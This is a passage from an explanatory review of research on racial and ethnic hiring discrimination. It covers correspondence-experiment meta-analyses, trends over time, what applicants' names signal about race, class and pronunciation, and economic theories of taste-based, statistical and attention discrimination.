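| Southern European | 0.70 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Eastern European | 0.72 | 0.53–0.99 |
| Northern or Western European | 0.82 | 0.67–1.00 |
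| Latin American or Caribbean | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |

The version published in 2023 has somewhat smaller penalties. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a 2025 IZA World of Labor article by Lippens and Baert with Brecht Neyt, summarizes it. Ethnic minorities received 29 percent fewer callbacks overall, and Middle Eastern and North African applicants 41 percent fewer. The order of the groups is similar. Some other groups fare at least as badly as ethnic minorities overall. Applicants with disabilities received 41 percent fewer callbacks than those without, and older applicants 34 percent fewer than younger ones.

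These averages partly reflect where researchers tested each group. Most experiments with Latin American names were in the United States, while those with Arab names were often in Europe. With extreme results removed, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.68 in the Americas and 0.56 in Europe. The ratio for applicants of West Asian origin, such as Kurds and Armenians, was 0.53 in Asia and 0.78 in Europe. When Quillian and colleagues compared groups within the same countries, they found about equal penalties for Black, Asian, and Middle Eastern or North African applicants. The worldwide table is therefore weak evidence that employers in any given country treat Arab applicants worse than Black ones.

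More recent work also gives more reason to worry about publication bias. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalyzed 283 correspondence studies with about 1.4 million applications, covering ethnicity and other grounds. The conventional method again showed 41 percent fewer callbacks for Middle Eastern and North African applicants. But many estimates shrank once Lippens corrected for the tendency of small experiments to report larger effects. The estimate for Asian applicants changed especially sharply. After further adjustment for the design of the experiments, it was only 7 percent fewer callbacks, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

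That correction may go too far. It leaves τ² out of the weights, so a few very large experiments dominate the result, as in the example where the larger experiment counted 13 times as much instead of five. Small experiments can also find more discrimination for legitimate reasons, such as researchers choosing jobs or groups where they expected a serious problem. The very large American experiments also found a penalty, so the evidence that it exists does not depend on small ones. However, its average size is less certain than the narrow intervals in the table suggest.

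### Has discrimination declined?

In the United States, the 2017 analysis found no change in the penalty for Black applicants over 25 years and modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. Accounting for applicants' education, the occupation and the local labour market made little difference to either result.

A draft of *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities in Six Western Countries* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) extended the comparison to six countries, using 90 studies from 1969 to 2019 with 174,079 applications. The trend across all six was flat, with the white advantage growing by about 0.01 percent a year. Adjusting for the countries, groups and methods in the studies raised the estimate to 0.37 percent a year, or about 10 percent over 25 years, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

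Although the average did not change, discrimination fell in France, where it remained high by international standards, and rose in the Netherlands. Quillian and Lee found no decline in Britain, Canada, Germany or the United States, but the evidence is thin for Canada, which had seven studies, the last from 2011, and for Germany, which had six. Discrimination against Middle Eastern and North African applicants was greater in the 2000s than in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that the terrorist attacks of those years and the wars that followed contributed. Summarizing the published version for Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), Quillian said that "on average, there has been no change".

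Lippens and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in Europe. In their working paper, the estimated callback ratio there rose from 0.56 in 2006 to 0.79 in 2020, which would mean the penalty fell by about half. They found no trend in the Americas.

The best explanation for the disagreement is that researchers began to test different groups. Between 2015 and 2020, a larger share of European experiments used applicants of European or Turkish origin, who face smaller penalties, and a smaller share used Middle Eastern and North African applicants. Lippens, Baert and Neyt (2025) attribute the whole apparent decline to this shift.

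The mix of groups tested can change the average ratio substantially. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the ratio is always 0.55 for North African applicants and 0.80 for Italian applicants. If 70 percent of experiments test North Africans and the rest test Italians, the average is 0.625. If only 30 percent test North Africans, it is 0.725, even though employers' behavior hasn't changed. Quillian and Lee reduced this problem by leaving out European minorities and adjusting for the group in each experiment.

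Lippens and colleagues also covered more of Europe than the other analysis, but only about 15 years, and they used only studies in English and excluded tests with actors. *Ethnic Discrimination in Hiring Decisions*, an earlier review by Zschirnt and Ruedin (2016), examined experiments from 1990 to 2015. Its comparison of 26 experiments from the European Union even showed the opposite trend, with more discrimination after 2000 than before. There are so few experiments per country and decade that the choice of sample can reverse the trend.

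### Discrimination and the state of the economy

A flat trend over decades could still hide rises and falls within them. Employers who have many applicants can turn minorities away at little cost, whereas those short of staff may leave jobs unfilled if they do. Lippens tested this idea by matching experiments to the unemployment and vacancy rates at the time. One measure compares unemployment, U, with a benchmark that also depends on the vacancy rate, V:

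gap = U − √(U × V)

If 8 percent of workers are unemployed and 2 percent of jobs are vacant, the benchmark is 4 percent and the gap is 4 points. In Western Europe, each extra point in the gap lowered the callback ratio for ethnic minorities by about 7 percent. A 4-point gap would therefore lower a ratio of 0.80 to roughly 0.60.

The evidence for this result is mixed. Lippens found no such pattern in North America, and none on this measure in Europe as a whole, where Spain was an extreme case. Discrimination against Asian and European minorities appeared to lessen when unemployment rose. The earlier nine-country analysis had found no effect of local unemployment. A possible effect still matters for trends, because experiments run during a recession and a boom could produce different results even if employers' attitudes stayed the same. Politics can have a similar short-term effect. Quillian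 and Lee cite research in Minneapolis that found more discrimination against Somali applicants after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

### Hiring compared with renting

Researchers also run correspondence experiments on landlords, sending them enquiries from fictitious tenants. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) compared the labour and rental markets using experiments published between 2000 and 2024. For race and ethnicity, they had 1,670 estimates from 223 studies in 33 countries.

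Ethnic minorities did worse in hiring than in renting. The ratio of minority to majority replies was about 15 percent lower in hiring, with an interval from 6 to 25 percent. If minority tenants received 80 positive replies for every 100 that majority tenants received, minority job applicants would receive about 69. In a separate calculation that corrected for publication bias, the difference was only 7 percent, which would raise the 69 to about 75. Small experiments in these data tended to report larger penalties, so the lower estimate deserves at least as much attention.

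Applicants from poorer backgrounds faced the reverse pattern, with more discrimination in renting than in hiring. Devos and colleagues suggest that landlords worry about unpaid rent, while employers think more about how a person will get on with colleagues and customers, but they did not test this explanation. The reversal counts against the idea that employers are simply more selective than landlords about everyone.

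### What happens after the callback

Nearly all of these figures stop at the first reply. The 12 experiments that followed trained testers through to job offers give an idea of what they miss. Quillian, Lee and Oliver analysed them in 2020, and *Racial discrimination in employment today*, a blog post about their work, quotes the results. Expressed as minority outcomes divided by majority outcomes, they were:

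| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Callbacks per application | 0.65 |
| Job offers per callback | 0.65 |
| Job offers per application | 0.41 |

A minority applicant is 65 percent as likely as an equally qualified majority applicant to get an interview, and then 65 percent as likely to turn that interview into an offer. Multiplying the two makes the minority applicant about 42 percent as likely to get an offer overall, close to the 41 percent that the researchers estimated directly.

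The second penalty must come from employers who were willing to interview at least some minority applicants, because employers who refuse them all never reach that stage. Quillian, Lee and Oliver conclude that discrimination usually lowers a minority applicant's chances at each step and is rarely an outright ban.

The size of the later penalty is uncertain. With only 12 experiments, the interval for the overall ratio runs from 0.28 to 0.60. The use of testers may also affect the estimate. In the nine-country analysis, the white advantage was about 12 percent larger with in-person tests than with written ones, either because the testers' behaviour affected the result or because an applicant's appearance reveals ethnicity more clearly than a name.

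## Do employers respond to ethnicity or to something else the name suggests?

Besides an applicant's likely ethnic group, a name can suggest a poor family, little schooling, foreign birth or a certain age, and it may be hard to pronounce. Any of these could reduce callbacks, so the callback gap between applicants named Emily and Lakisha may not come from race alone. Researchers have tested each of these alternative explanations. Class and pronunciation may explain part of the gap, but no alternative has explained all of it.

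### Which names do people recognise as Black?

Names convey ethnicity less reliably than many researchers assume. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans what race or ethnicity they associated with different names. He used 80 Black and 80 white first names, most of them classified by the mothers' race in New York birth records, and randomly added surnames to some.

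| What people saw | Black first names taken for Black | White first names taken for white |
|---|---|---|
| First name only | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| With a surname from the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| With a surname from the other group | 66.5% | 67.9% |

Names vary widely around these averages. More than 95 percent of people took Tanisha, Jamal and DaShawn to be Black when the names were paired with a Black surname, but fewer than 65 percent took Bria, Sade or Lyric to be Black even with such a surname.

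Birth records alone do not predict which names people will recognise as Black. About 92 percent of New York children named DaQuan had Black mothers, and the same was true of children named Jabari. But only 13 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57 percent of the Jabaris'. Gaddis found that people recognised Black names 92 percent of the time when the names were typical of the least educated mothers, but only 60 percent of the time when they were typical of the most educated. Experimenters therefore face a difficult choice, because the names that most clearly suggest a Black applicant often also suggest a poor background.

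If a name matters only through the race an employer perceives, a simple formula shows how much poor recognition shrinks the measured gap:

measured gap = gap among employers who notice × (share who take the Black names for Black − share who take the white names for Black)

Suppose that employers who notice an applicant's race call back Black applicants 3 percentage points less often than white applicants. If 80 percent of employers recognise the Black names and none mistake the white names for Black ones, the experiment will show a gap of 2.4 points, but if only a third recognise the Black names, the gap will be 1 point.

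### An American experiment that found no gap

This helps explain a well-known null result. Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016), in *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, sent nearly 9,000 fictitious résumés to employers in seven American cities and found little evidence that employers preferred any racial group. They signalled race mainly through surnames. Their Black applicants had surnames such as Washington and Jefferson, which belong mostly to Black Americans, but first names that were common among white people or had no clear racial association.

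In Gaddis's survey, 68 percent of people who saw a white first name with a Black surname took the person for white. Fewer than 32 percent took the person for Black, since some gave another answer or none. If employers read the names the same way, a true gap of 3 points in callback rates would shrink to about 1 point. With 3,000 applications per group and a callback rate of 10 percent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the effect.

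Only about half the people with some of the surnames in Gaddis's survey, such as Jackson, are Black, so Washington may have been a clearer signal than his average suggests. But he asked people directly about race, whereas a busy recruiter may not think about a surname at all. Gaddis also points to two other experiments on similar questions, run at about the same time in many of the same cities. They used different names and led to quite different conclusions about race.

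But the null result could also mean that employers recognised the Black applicants and treated them equally because nothing suggested that they were poor. Darolia and colleagues deliberately chose names without a strong class association. Their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a failure to notice race, so the evidence on class has to come from elsewhere.

### Who has a distinctively Black name?

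The link between Black names and poverty is real, but it is fairly recent. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, examined more than 16 million California births from 1961 to 2000. They scored each first name from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × P(name | Black) ÷ [P(name | Black) + P(name | white)]

P(name | Black) and P(name | white) are the shares of Black and white babies who receive the name that year. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, one four times as common among Black babies scores 80, and one given only to Black babies scores 100.

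In the 1960s, Black and white parents chose fairly similar names, and a Black child's name was a poor guide to the family's circumstances. In the early 1970s, many Black parents of all backgrounds turned to distinctive names, which Fryer and Levitt attribute to the Black Power movement. These names became concentrated among the children of young, poor and unmarried mothers with little schooling only in the 1980s and 1990s. In earlier periods, distinctively Black names may have been associated with advantage. *The Mortality Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, which uses death certificates from four states between 1802 and 1970, finds that Black men with such names lived more than a year longer than other Black men.

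An employer in the 1990s could have learned something about an applicant's background from her name that the rest of her résumé would not show. Fryer and Levitt scored names from 0 to 100 by how distinctively Black they were, and compared Black women of the same age and education who lived in the same postal area. Women whose names scored 100 were about 10 percentage points more likely to have had a teenage mother than those whose names scored 50, and 9 points more likely to have had an unmarried mother. Fryer and Levitt had no direct measure of whether these differences in background predict how well someone works.

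Fryer and Levitt also asked whether a distinctive name harms the person who has it. They matched the birth certificates of Black women born in California in 1973 and 1974 with those of the children the women later had. Women with more distinctive names were worse off as adults, but the difference mostly disappeared once the study accounted for the circumstances of the women's own births. After that adjustment, raising a name's distinctiveness score from 50 to 100 changed the chance of being unmarried at a child's birth by only 0.2 percentage points and had no detectable effect on years of education or on having private health insurance.

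This need not contradict the callback experiments, because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. Fryer and Levitt compared Black women with other Black women, all of whom an employer would recognise as Black at an interview. If an employer refuses to hire Black workers, a Black woman named Emily gets the interview but not the job. Fryer and Levitt add that some employers do not discriminate and that people find relatively few jobs through advertisements.

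Their data also had no record of wages or job searches, so they could have missed a modest disadvantage. The working paper reported no negative causal impact of names, but the published version, Fryer and Levitt (2004), more cautiously reports no negative relationship between names and later outcomes after these adjustments.

### Do employers penalise names that suggest poverty?

If employers were reacting to class, they should call back applicants with middle-class Black names more often than those with working-class Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this using the education of mothers in Massachusetts as a measure of class. Among babies named Aisha, 77 percent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 31 percent of babies named Latonya. Yet employers in the experiment called back 2.2 percent of the Aishas and 9.1 percent of the Latonyas. Rasheed, a name more typical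 of educated mothers than Leroy, also received fewer callbacks. Within each of the four groups of names (Black and white, male and female), callbacks tended to fall slightly as mothers' education rose.

Chance could explain all four of these patterns. Each group had only nine names, with about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male one. The check also relies on birth records, which may not match what employers believe about a name. So the check is better evidence against a very large class effect than against a moderate one. A moderate effect is plausible, since about 92 percent of babies with the experiment's white names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61 percent for the Black women's names and 67 percent for the Black men's.

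In the same experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random, and applicants from richer or better-educated neighbourhoods received more callbacks. If a Black name hurt applicants mainly by suggesting poverty, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white ones, but it did not.

Surveys show that people infer social class from ethnically distinctive names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys covering 1,000 full names and 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents associated white and Asian names with the most education and income, Black names with less, and Hispanic names with the least. In one survey, respondents also learned each person's degree, but they still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same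 degree. The difference was much smaller, though still present, for graduates of Ivy League universities.

Recruiters may therefore still associate a name with a class even when the résumé lists a degree. But the respondents were asked about class, and recruiters may not think about it when they read a name.

### Separating beliefs about class from beliefs about race

In *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, Abel and Burger (2023) measured what people believed about a name and then had them choose whom to hire. They recruited 1,500 Americans to act as employers, more than half of whom had hiring experience. The first names came from 30 real workers who had copied information from financial receipts. Participants first estimated, for example, how many of ten people named Darryl were Black, and how old and how educated they were. They also judged each name for traits such as responsibility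 and guessed how accurately the worker had copied the receipts. Then they chose between pairs of names and earned a ten-cent bonus each time they picked the more accurate worker.

Participants were 29.6 percentage points less likely to choose a worker they believed to be Black than one they believed to be white. Abel and Burger then adjusted for the other beliefs:

| Beliefs held constant | Remaining racial gap |
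|---|---|
| None | 29.6 points |
| Accuracy at the task | 21.3 points |
| Personal traits, such as responsibility | 20.3 points |
| Age, education, accuracy and traits | 13.1 points |

So beliefs about education, skill and character accounted for more than half of the gap, but a substantial part remained. These numbers do not apply directly to real hiring, because the participants were given only a first name and had to guess some of the information that a résumé contains.

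Some participants thought that most people named Jackson were Black, and others thought that most were white. Abel and Burger compared answers about the same name, which holds constant whatever else most people associate with it, such as its sound or its usual social class. Across all names, participants expected 0.73 fewer years of education for a name they considered entirely Black than for one they considered entirely white. For the same name, the difference was still 0.61 years. They also expected accuracy at the task to be 25 percent lower across all names and 15 percent lower for the same name.

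This suggests that much of the class association comes from perceived race. People seem to expect less education because they think the person is Black, not only because they think the name is working-class. The evidence is still a correlation between participants' answers, because researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs.

The racial gap in hiring choices also persisted when Abel and Burger left out the distinctively Black names. That counts against the idea that Darolia and colleagues found no gap because their Black applicants had names without a class association. An ordinary first name does not seem to protect applicants from discrimination once people believe they are Black.

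### Age

Names go in and out of fashion, so they also suggest age. Johfre tested how people read 228 American names and found that most strongly suggested an age, and that people were much more likely to read older-sounding names as white. People's guesses matched the real ages poorly, so researchers cannot rely on birth records to correct for this. In Abel and Burger's data, people expected someone with a Black name to be 6.5 years younger than someone with a white name, but only 1.4 years younger when the comparison was within the same name.

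Age is an unlikely explanation for the callback gap. Employers generally prefer younger applicants, so a younger-sounding name should usually help. Most résumés also give dates of education or employment, which are a better guide to age than a name.

### Foreignness and language

An employer may read the name of an immigrant's child as a sign of foreign birth, a foreign degree or weak language skills. Oreopoulos (2009), in *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, tested this by sending about 6,000 résumés to employers in Toronto. He varied the name, the country of the degree, the place of previous work and the languages listed. Among applicants who had Canadian degrees and Canadian experience and differed only in name, employers invited 16 percent of those with English names to interview and 11 percent of those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names, a callback ratio of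 about 0.7.

Canadian education and experience should have settled most doubts about whether these applicants could work in Canada, but recruiters still cited worries about language to justify passing over them. The published version, Oreopoulos (2011), which used about 13,000 résumés, shows that this explanation is incomplete. The penalty did not shrink when applicants listed fluency in several languages, experience at a multinational firm, a degree from a highly selective university or extracurricular activities.

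Employers whose only worry was that applicants had overstated their language skills could easily have checked. J-PAL's *Discrimination Against Skilled Immigrants in the Canadian Labor Market*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments, points out that a short telephone call would answer the question.

Oreopoulos also included applicants with an English first name and a Chinese surname. Such a name still indicates Chinese ancestry, but in surveys, Americans are more likely to assume that someone is a US citizen if the person has an English first name and an Asian surname than if both names are Asian. If employers penalized Chinese names only because they assumed the applicants were born abroad, the penalty should largely disappear for this group. Abel and Burger cite the Canadian experiment as evidence that immigrants with Asian surnames receive fewer callbacks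 than those with English ones. Surnames may therefore matter more for Asian applicants than for Black Americans, many of whom have the same surnames as white Americans.

Employers also discriminated against applicants with Greek names, so an unfamiliar European name can carry a penalty. But foreignness alone cannot explain why white immigrants faced a much smaller penalty than non-white applicants in the nine-country comparison. It explains even less of the discrimination against applicants named Lakisha and Jamal, because those names do not suggest that the applicant is an immigrant.

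### Names that are hard to pronounce

A recruiter may hesitate to telephone someone whose name looks hard to say, or may feel less comfortable with it. Ge and Wu (2024), in *How Do You Say Your Name?*, studied more than 1,500 new economics PhDs from about 100 American programmes. Candidates whose names took longer to pronounce were less likely to get an academic or tenure-track job, and those who got one tended to start at universities with weaker research records. According to a *Wall Street Journal* summary in the American Name Society's *Unique and Hard-to-Pronounce Names on the Job Market*, a complex name lowered the chance of an academic job by 10 percent overall, but by 5 percent for graduates of top programmes.

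Economists with hard-to-pronounce names may also differ from other economists in nationality, field or fluency in English, so these results alone do not prove that pronunciation matters. Ge and Wu therefore reanalysed the American and Canadian experiments, in which the researchers had assigned names at random. Applicants with harder names received fewer callbacks, both among Black applicants in Boston and Chicago and among applicants with ethnic names in Toronto. Ge and Wu estimate that pronunciation difficulty explains 10 to 50 percent of the penalty for ethnic names, mostly among applicants with weaker résumés.

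Even the highest estimate leaves half of the penalty unexplained. The estimates vary widely partly because experimenters can randomly assign names to résumés but not how difficult each name is to pronounce. With only nine names per group in the Boston and Chicago experiment, a few unpopular names could create a pattern. Hard names may also seem more foreign or more strongly Black, in which case an effect of ethnicity would be mistaken for an effect of pronunciation. Bertrand and Mullainathan also tested for a simpler effect of unfamiliarity and found no consistent preference for the more common names within each group.

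### What a name experiment identifies

A correspondence experiment measures the effect of everything a name conveys to an employer, including race, class, assumed education and ease of pronunciation. Random assignment of names shows that the name caused the callback gap, but not which of its associations was responsible.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw in these experiments that names also suggest class. Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that class distorts the measurement of racial discrimination, so experimenters should choose Black and white names that suggest the same class. The second is that class is part of how racial discrimination works. If employers reject Black applicants because they assume that Black people are poor, then removing that assumption from the experiment also removes some of the discrimination. Abel and Burger's comparisons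 within the same name favour the second view, at least for education. But that view does not fit everything a name conveys, since the difficulty of pronouncing a name is not a belief about an ethnic group.

Experimenters can now make this choice deliberately, because researchers have measured what people associate with hundreds of names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. Another dataset records more than 4,000 Americans' impressions of 600 full names, covering race, income, education and citizenship. Even the best names in that dataset do not signal race perfectly. In it, 89 percent of people took Lakisha Jackson for Black, and 93 percent took Thomas Wagner for white. Experimenters can use such lists to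 choose names that suggest the same class, or to vary race and class separately and see whether the racial gap changes. The choice of names matters just as much in experiments that test machines.

Kline and colleagues explain that under US law, an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. Someone who rejects Lakisha because he assumes that Black applicants are badly educated has still treated her differently because of race. Rejecting an applicant who is assumed to be foreign may also break the law, because the Civil Rights Act covers national origin too.

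The harder case is an employer who dislikes all working-class names, regardless of race. US federal employment law does not protect social class as such. But Fryer and Levitt note that the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* restricted neutral policies that disproportionately exclude Black applicants, so a rule against working-class names could still be unlawful because of its adverse impact. They think even an employer with only Black applicants would probably break the law by using names to choose among them.

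The moral case also does not depend on fully separating the effects of race and class. The applicants in these experiments had equivalent qualifications, and people rarely choose their own names. A woman who loses an interview because her name suggests a poor childhood loses it for something that she did not control and that her résumé may already have disproved. Real applicants with such names also face employers' assumptions about race and class together.

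The results are less informative about Black applicants in general. Only 19 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 received a name more common among Black families than white ones, according to Gaddis. Most of the others had names such as Anthony, Ashley or Joshua, which tell an employer little about race. The 3-point callback gap for Lakisha and Jamal therefore does not measure the discrimination a Black applicant named Ashley faces, since she may lose no callbacks but meet the same prejudice at the interview.

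## Why do employers treat identical applicants differently?

Economists usually explain discrimination in one of two ways. Taste-based discrimination comes from employers', co-workers' or customers' dislike of a group. Statistical discrimination comes from judging an individual by beliefs about their group, whether true or false. Employers may also read some applications less carefully than others, or react to a name without being aware of it. Some evidence supports each of these mechanisms. An ordinary correspondence experiment cannot separate them, because an employer who dislikes Black applicants and one who underestimates them both fail to call back an applicant named Lakisha.

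### Dislike by employers, co-workers or customers

Gary Becker set out the theory of taste-based discrimination in 1957. In his theory, a prejudiced employer acts as if hiring a minority worker carried an extra cost, d:

perceived value = productivity − d

Suppose a Black applicant would produce $25 worth of work an hour and a white applicant $23, at the same wage. An employer whose prejudice leads them to discount the Black applicant's work by $3 an hour values it at $22, hires the white applicant and earns $2 an hour less. Prejudiced firms should therefore earn lower profits, and competition may eventually drive them out.

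A prejudiced employer could also hire the Black applicant at a lower wage. Neumark and Rich suggest that many don't because a minimum wage may prevent it, and because discrimination laws may be better at catching unequal pay than unequal hiring.

An unprejudiced employer may still turn minority applicants away to keep prejudiced customers or staff. Such discrimination can be profitable, so competition won't necessarily remove it. If customers are the cause, the callback gap should be larger in jobs that involve more contact with them. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no such pattern in Boston and Chicago. Kline and colleagues did find one in their much larger experiment, but it became too weak to distinguish from chance when they compared different jobs at the same company.

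The gap varied mainly by industry. After adjustment for chance, it averaged 4.0 percentage points at car dealers and related services and 2.7 points at restaurants, compared with 1.0 at banks and lenders. Companies in customer-facing industries discriminated more whether or not the job involved customers. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which employers avoid hiring minority workers only for jobs where customers would see them. Recruiting habits shared across a company or industry would fit the results better.

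Kline and colleagues also found smaller racial gaps at firms with higher profits per employee, as Becker's theory predicts. But a well-run company might both earn more and recruit more carefully, so the correlation doesn't show that prejudice lowers profits. The gaps had no clear relationship with sales or with employees' ratings of the firm.

There is less evidence about co-workers. Lippens, Dalle and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding ethnic hiring discrimination*, cite an experiment by Doris Weichselbaumer in which discrimination did not depend on whether the advertisement mentioned teamwork. Their own Belgian experiment partly supported the idea that discrimination is higher in jobs where colleagues have a lot of contact with each other.

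### Judging a person by the group

Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. An employer who cares only about productivity can't observe it directly, so she combines what the application suggests with what she believes about the applicant's group:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of quality in the group ÷ (variance of quality in the group + variance of the signal's error)

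The signal is the applicant's quality as judged from the application. The weight w is close to 1 when applications are a reliable guide to quality and close to 0 when they reveal little about it. Kline and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to adjust each company's measured gap towards the average.

Suppose an employer believes that quality averages 60 points among majority applicants and 50 among minority applicants, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. One applicant from each group sends a résumé that suggests a quality of 70. The employer estimates each applicant's quality by averaging the résumé score with the group average, giving more weight to the résumé the more accurate it is. If the résumé's error also has a standard deviation of 10, the résumé's weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.5, and the estimates are 65 for the majority applicant and 60 for the minority applicant.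 An employer who calls back everyone above 62 calls only the majority applicant. If the error's standard deviation is 5, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimates are 68 and 66, so both applicants get a call.

Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain showed in 1977 that discrimination can arise even if employers believe the group averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 50, but the employer finds minority résumés harder to interpret and gives them a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. A résumé that suggests 70 then produces an estimate of 66 for a majority applicant and 60 for a minority applicant, while one that suggests 30 produces estimates of 34 and 40. The lower weight moves estimates for minority applicants closer to the average, which hurts strong applicants and helps weak ones.

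This could explain why better résumés seemed to help white applicants more in Boston and Chicago. It could also make a group's disadvantage self-perpetuating, as Arrow suggested. If employers give minority applicants less credit for their skills, those applicants have less reason to acquire them, and employers' low expectations may come true.

The theory's main prediction is that reliable information about an individual should reduce discrimination. The evidence is mixed. Lippens and colleagues cite one experiment in which ethnic discrimination disappeared for applicants with twenty years of relevant experience, and another in which experience made no difference. In Oreopoulos's Canadian experiment, evidence of language skills did not reduce the penalty, although recruiters had named language as their main concern. Information did reduce discrimination in an American rental experiment that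 Neumark and Rich describe.

Some economists consider statistical discrimination easier to defend than discrimination based on dislike, because it treats people with the same expected productivity alike. Quillian and Midtbøen disagree, since the rejected applicant still loses an opportunity because of her race, whatever her abilities. They add that discrimination can create the inequalities that employers then use to justify it.

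### Mistaken beliefs

The classic theory assumes that employers are right about group averages, but they may be wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes two sources of mistaken beliefs. People exaggerate real differences between groups, as when they assume that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. Employers may also lack relevant information. For example, they may know a group's average in the whole population but not realise that its more capable members are the ones who apply.

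Experience does not always correct these mistakes. An employer who rarely hires from a group gets few chances to learn that she has underestimated it.

Mistaken beliefs are easy to confuse with dislike. In the example above, the minority applicant's estimate was 5 points lower because the employer believed the group average was 10 points lower. Several combinations of belief and dislike would produce the same decisions:

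| Difference the employer believes in | Effect on the estimate (w = 0.5) | Penalty from dislike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 0 | 5 points |
| 4 points | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| None | 0 | 5 points | 5 points |

Suppose a researcher measures workers' performance and finds that the two groups are equally productive. If she assumes that employers know this, she will attribute the whole 5 points to dislike, even if the real cause is a false belief.

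Studies of discrimination often assume that people's beliefs about groups are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62 percent discussed whether the cause was taste or statistics, but only 6.7 percent allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

Some researchers recommend asking decision-makers what they believe, or giving them accurate information and seeing whether their choices change. Abel and Burger took the first approach in their hiring experiment. Participants' stated beliefs did not account for all of the racial gap. The rest may reflect dislike, but it could also come from beliefs they were not asked about.

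### Employers who stop reading

Information on a résumé can help an applicant only if somebody reads it. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014) start from the same weighted average as Phelps, but let the employer choose how much effort to put into learning about each applicant. More effort makes the signal more accurate and increases w. The employer makes that effort only when it has a reasonable chance of changing her decision.

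Suppose again that an employer expects quality to average 60 among majority applicants and 50 among minority applicants, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and that reading an application would reveal the applicant's quality. If the job requires more than 70, the employer would find a suitable candidate in 15.9 percent of majority applications but only 2.3 percent of minority ones, and so saves time by skipping minority applications.

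A landlord who accepts any applicant who scores above 40 has the opposite incentive. He would accept nearly everyone without reading about them, so information is useful mainly for finding people to reject. He expects 15.9 percent of minority applicants and 2.3 percent of majority applicants to be unsuitable, so he investigates the minority applicants more closely. In both cases, the choice of whom to read about hurts minority applicants.

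Bartoš and colleagues tracked what employers and landlords read about applicants. In the Czech Republic and Germany, they emailed job applications that contained a link to a résumé and recorded whether the employer opened it. Employers put less effort into opening and reading the résumés of applicants with minority names. German employers also put in less effort when the application mentioned recent unemployment.

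The researchers replied to 1,800 Czech rental advertisements, and some of their emails linked to the applicant's personal website. Landlords opened the website for 41 percent of applicants with Roma or Asian names and 33 percent of those with majority names. But they invited only 49 percent of the minority applicants to a viewing, compared with 72 percent of the majority applicants.

The contrast between the two markets is good evidence for the theory, because people who simply avoided minority applicants should have read less about them in both. It does not show why employers expect less of these applicants. Dislike can also discourage reading, because an applicant's "quality" in the model can include how much the employer or the customers would like dealing with them.

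Limited attention is another possible explanation for why good résumés raise callbacks less for Black applicants. An employer who stops reading at the name never sees the honours or extra experience, so adding more won't help.

### Unconscious reactions and local discretion

Employers might also react to a name without intending to discriminate. Psychologists often study such reactions with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people associate groups with positive or negative words. Quillian and Midtbøen cite a Swedish experiment by Dan-Olof Rooth that linked negative implicit attitudes to discrimination in hiring, but they consider the wider evidence on unconscious bias inconclusive.

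Kline and colleagues compared their callback gaps with each county's average score on this test. Gaps were larger where residents showed more bias, and in media markets where people searched the web more often for racial slurs. But both relationships were modest, and a county's average score is weak evidence about the person reading the applications.

Hiring procedures predicted discrimination better. Kline and colleagues counted the different phone numbers from which each company called applicants, relative to the number of jobs that produced a callback. A company that used few numbers for many jobs probably handled recruitment centrally. This measure of centralisation was the strongest predictor of a smaller racial gap. (To avoid a circular result, the researchers used the phone numbers from one half of a company's jobs to predict centralisation in the other half.)

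Central recruiters may follow fixed rules where a local manager would rely on instinct. They may also have more time for each application, or expect someone to check their decisions. Of the 108 firms, the 72 federal contractors, which the government holds to stricter standards, also had smaller gaps and tended to recruit more centrally. These comparisons don't prove that centralising recruitment would reduce discrimination, because companies that centralise may differ in other ways.

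### Can researchers tell taste from statistics?

Researchers often test one prediction at a time, for example by checking whether discrimination rises with customer contact. According to a 2022 systematic review by Louis Lippens and colleagues, such a study may find the predicted pattern and credit one theory without ruling out explanations from the other.

In a Belgian experiment, researchers sent 1,780 applications and tested fourteen predictions from the two theories together, using data on the applicants, vacancies, occupations, organisations and industries. Non-Flemish applicants faced less discrimination at large organisations and at non-profits. The results partly supported the prediction that employers discriminate more when they can fill vacancies easily.

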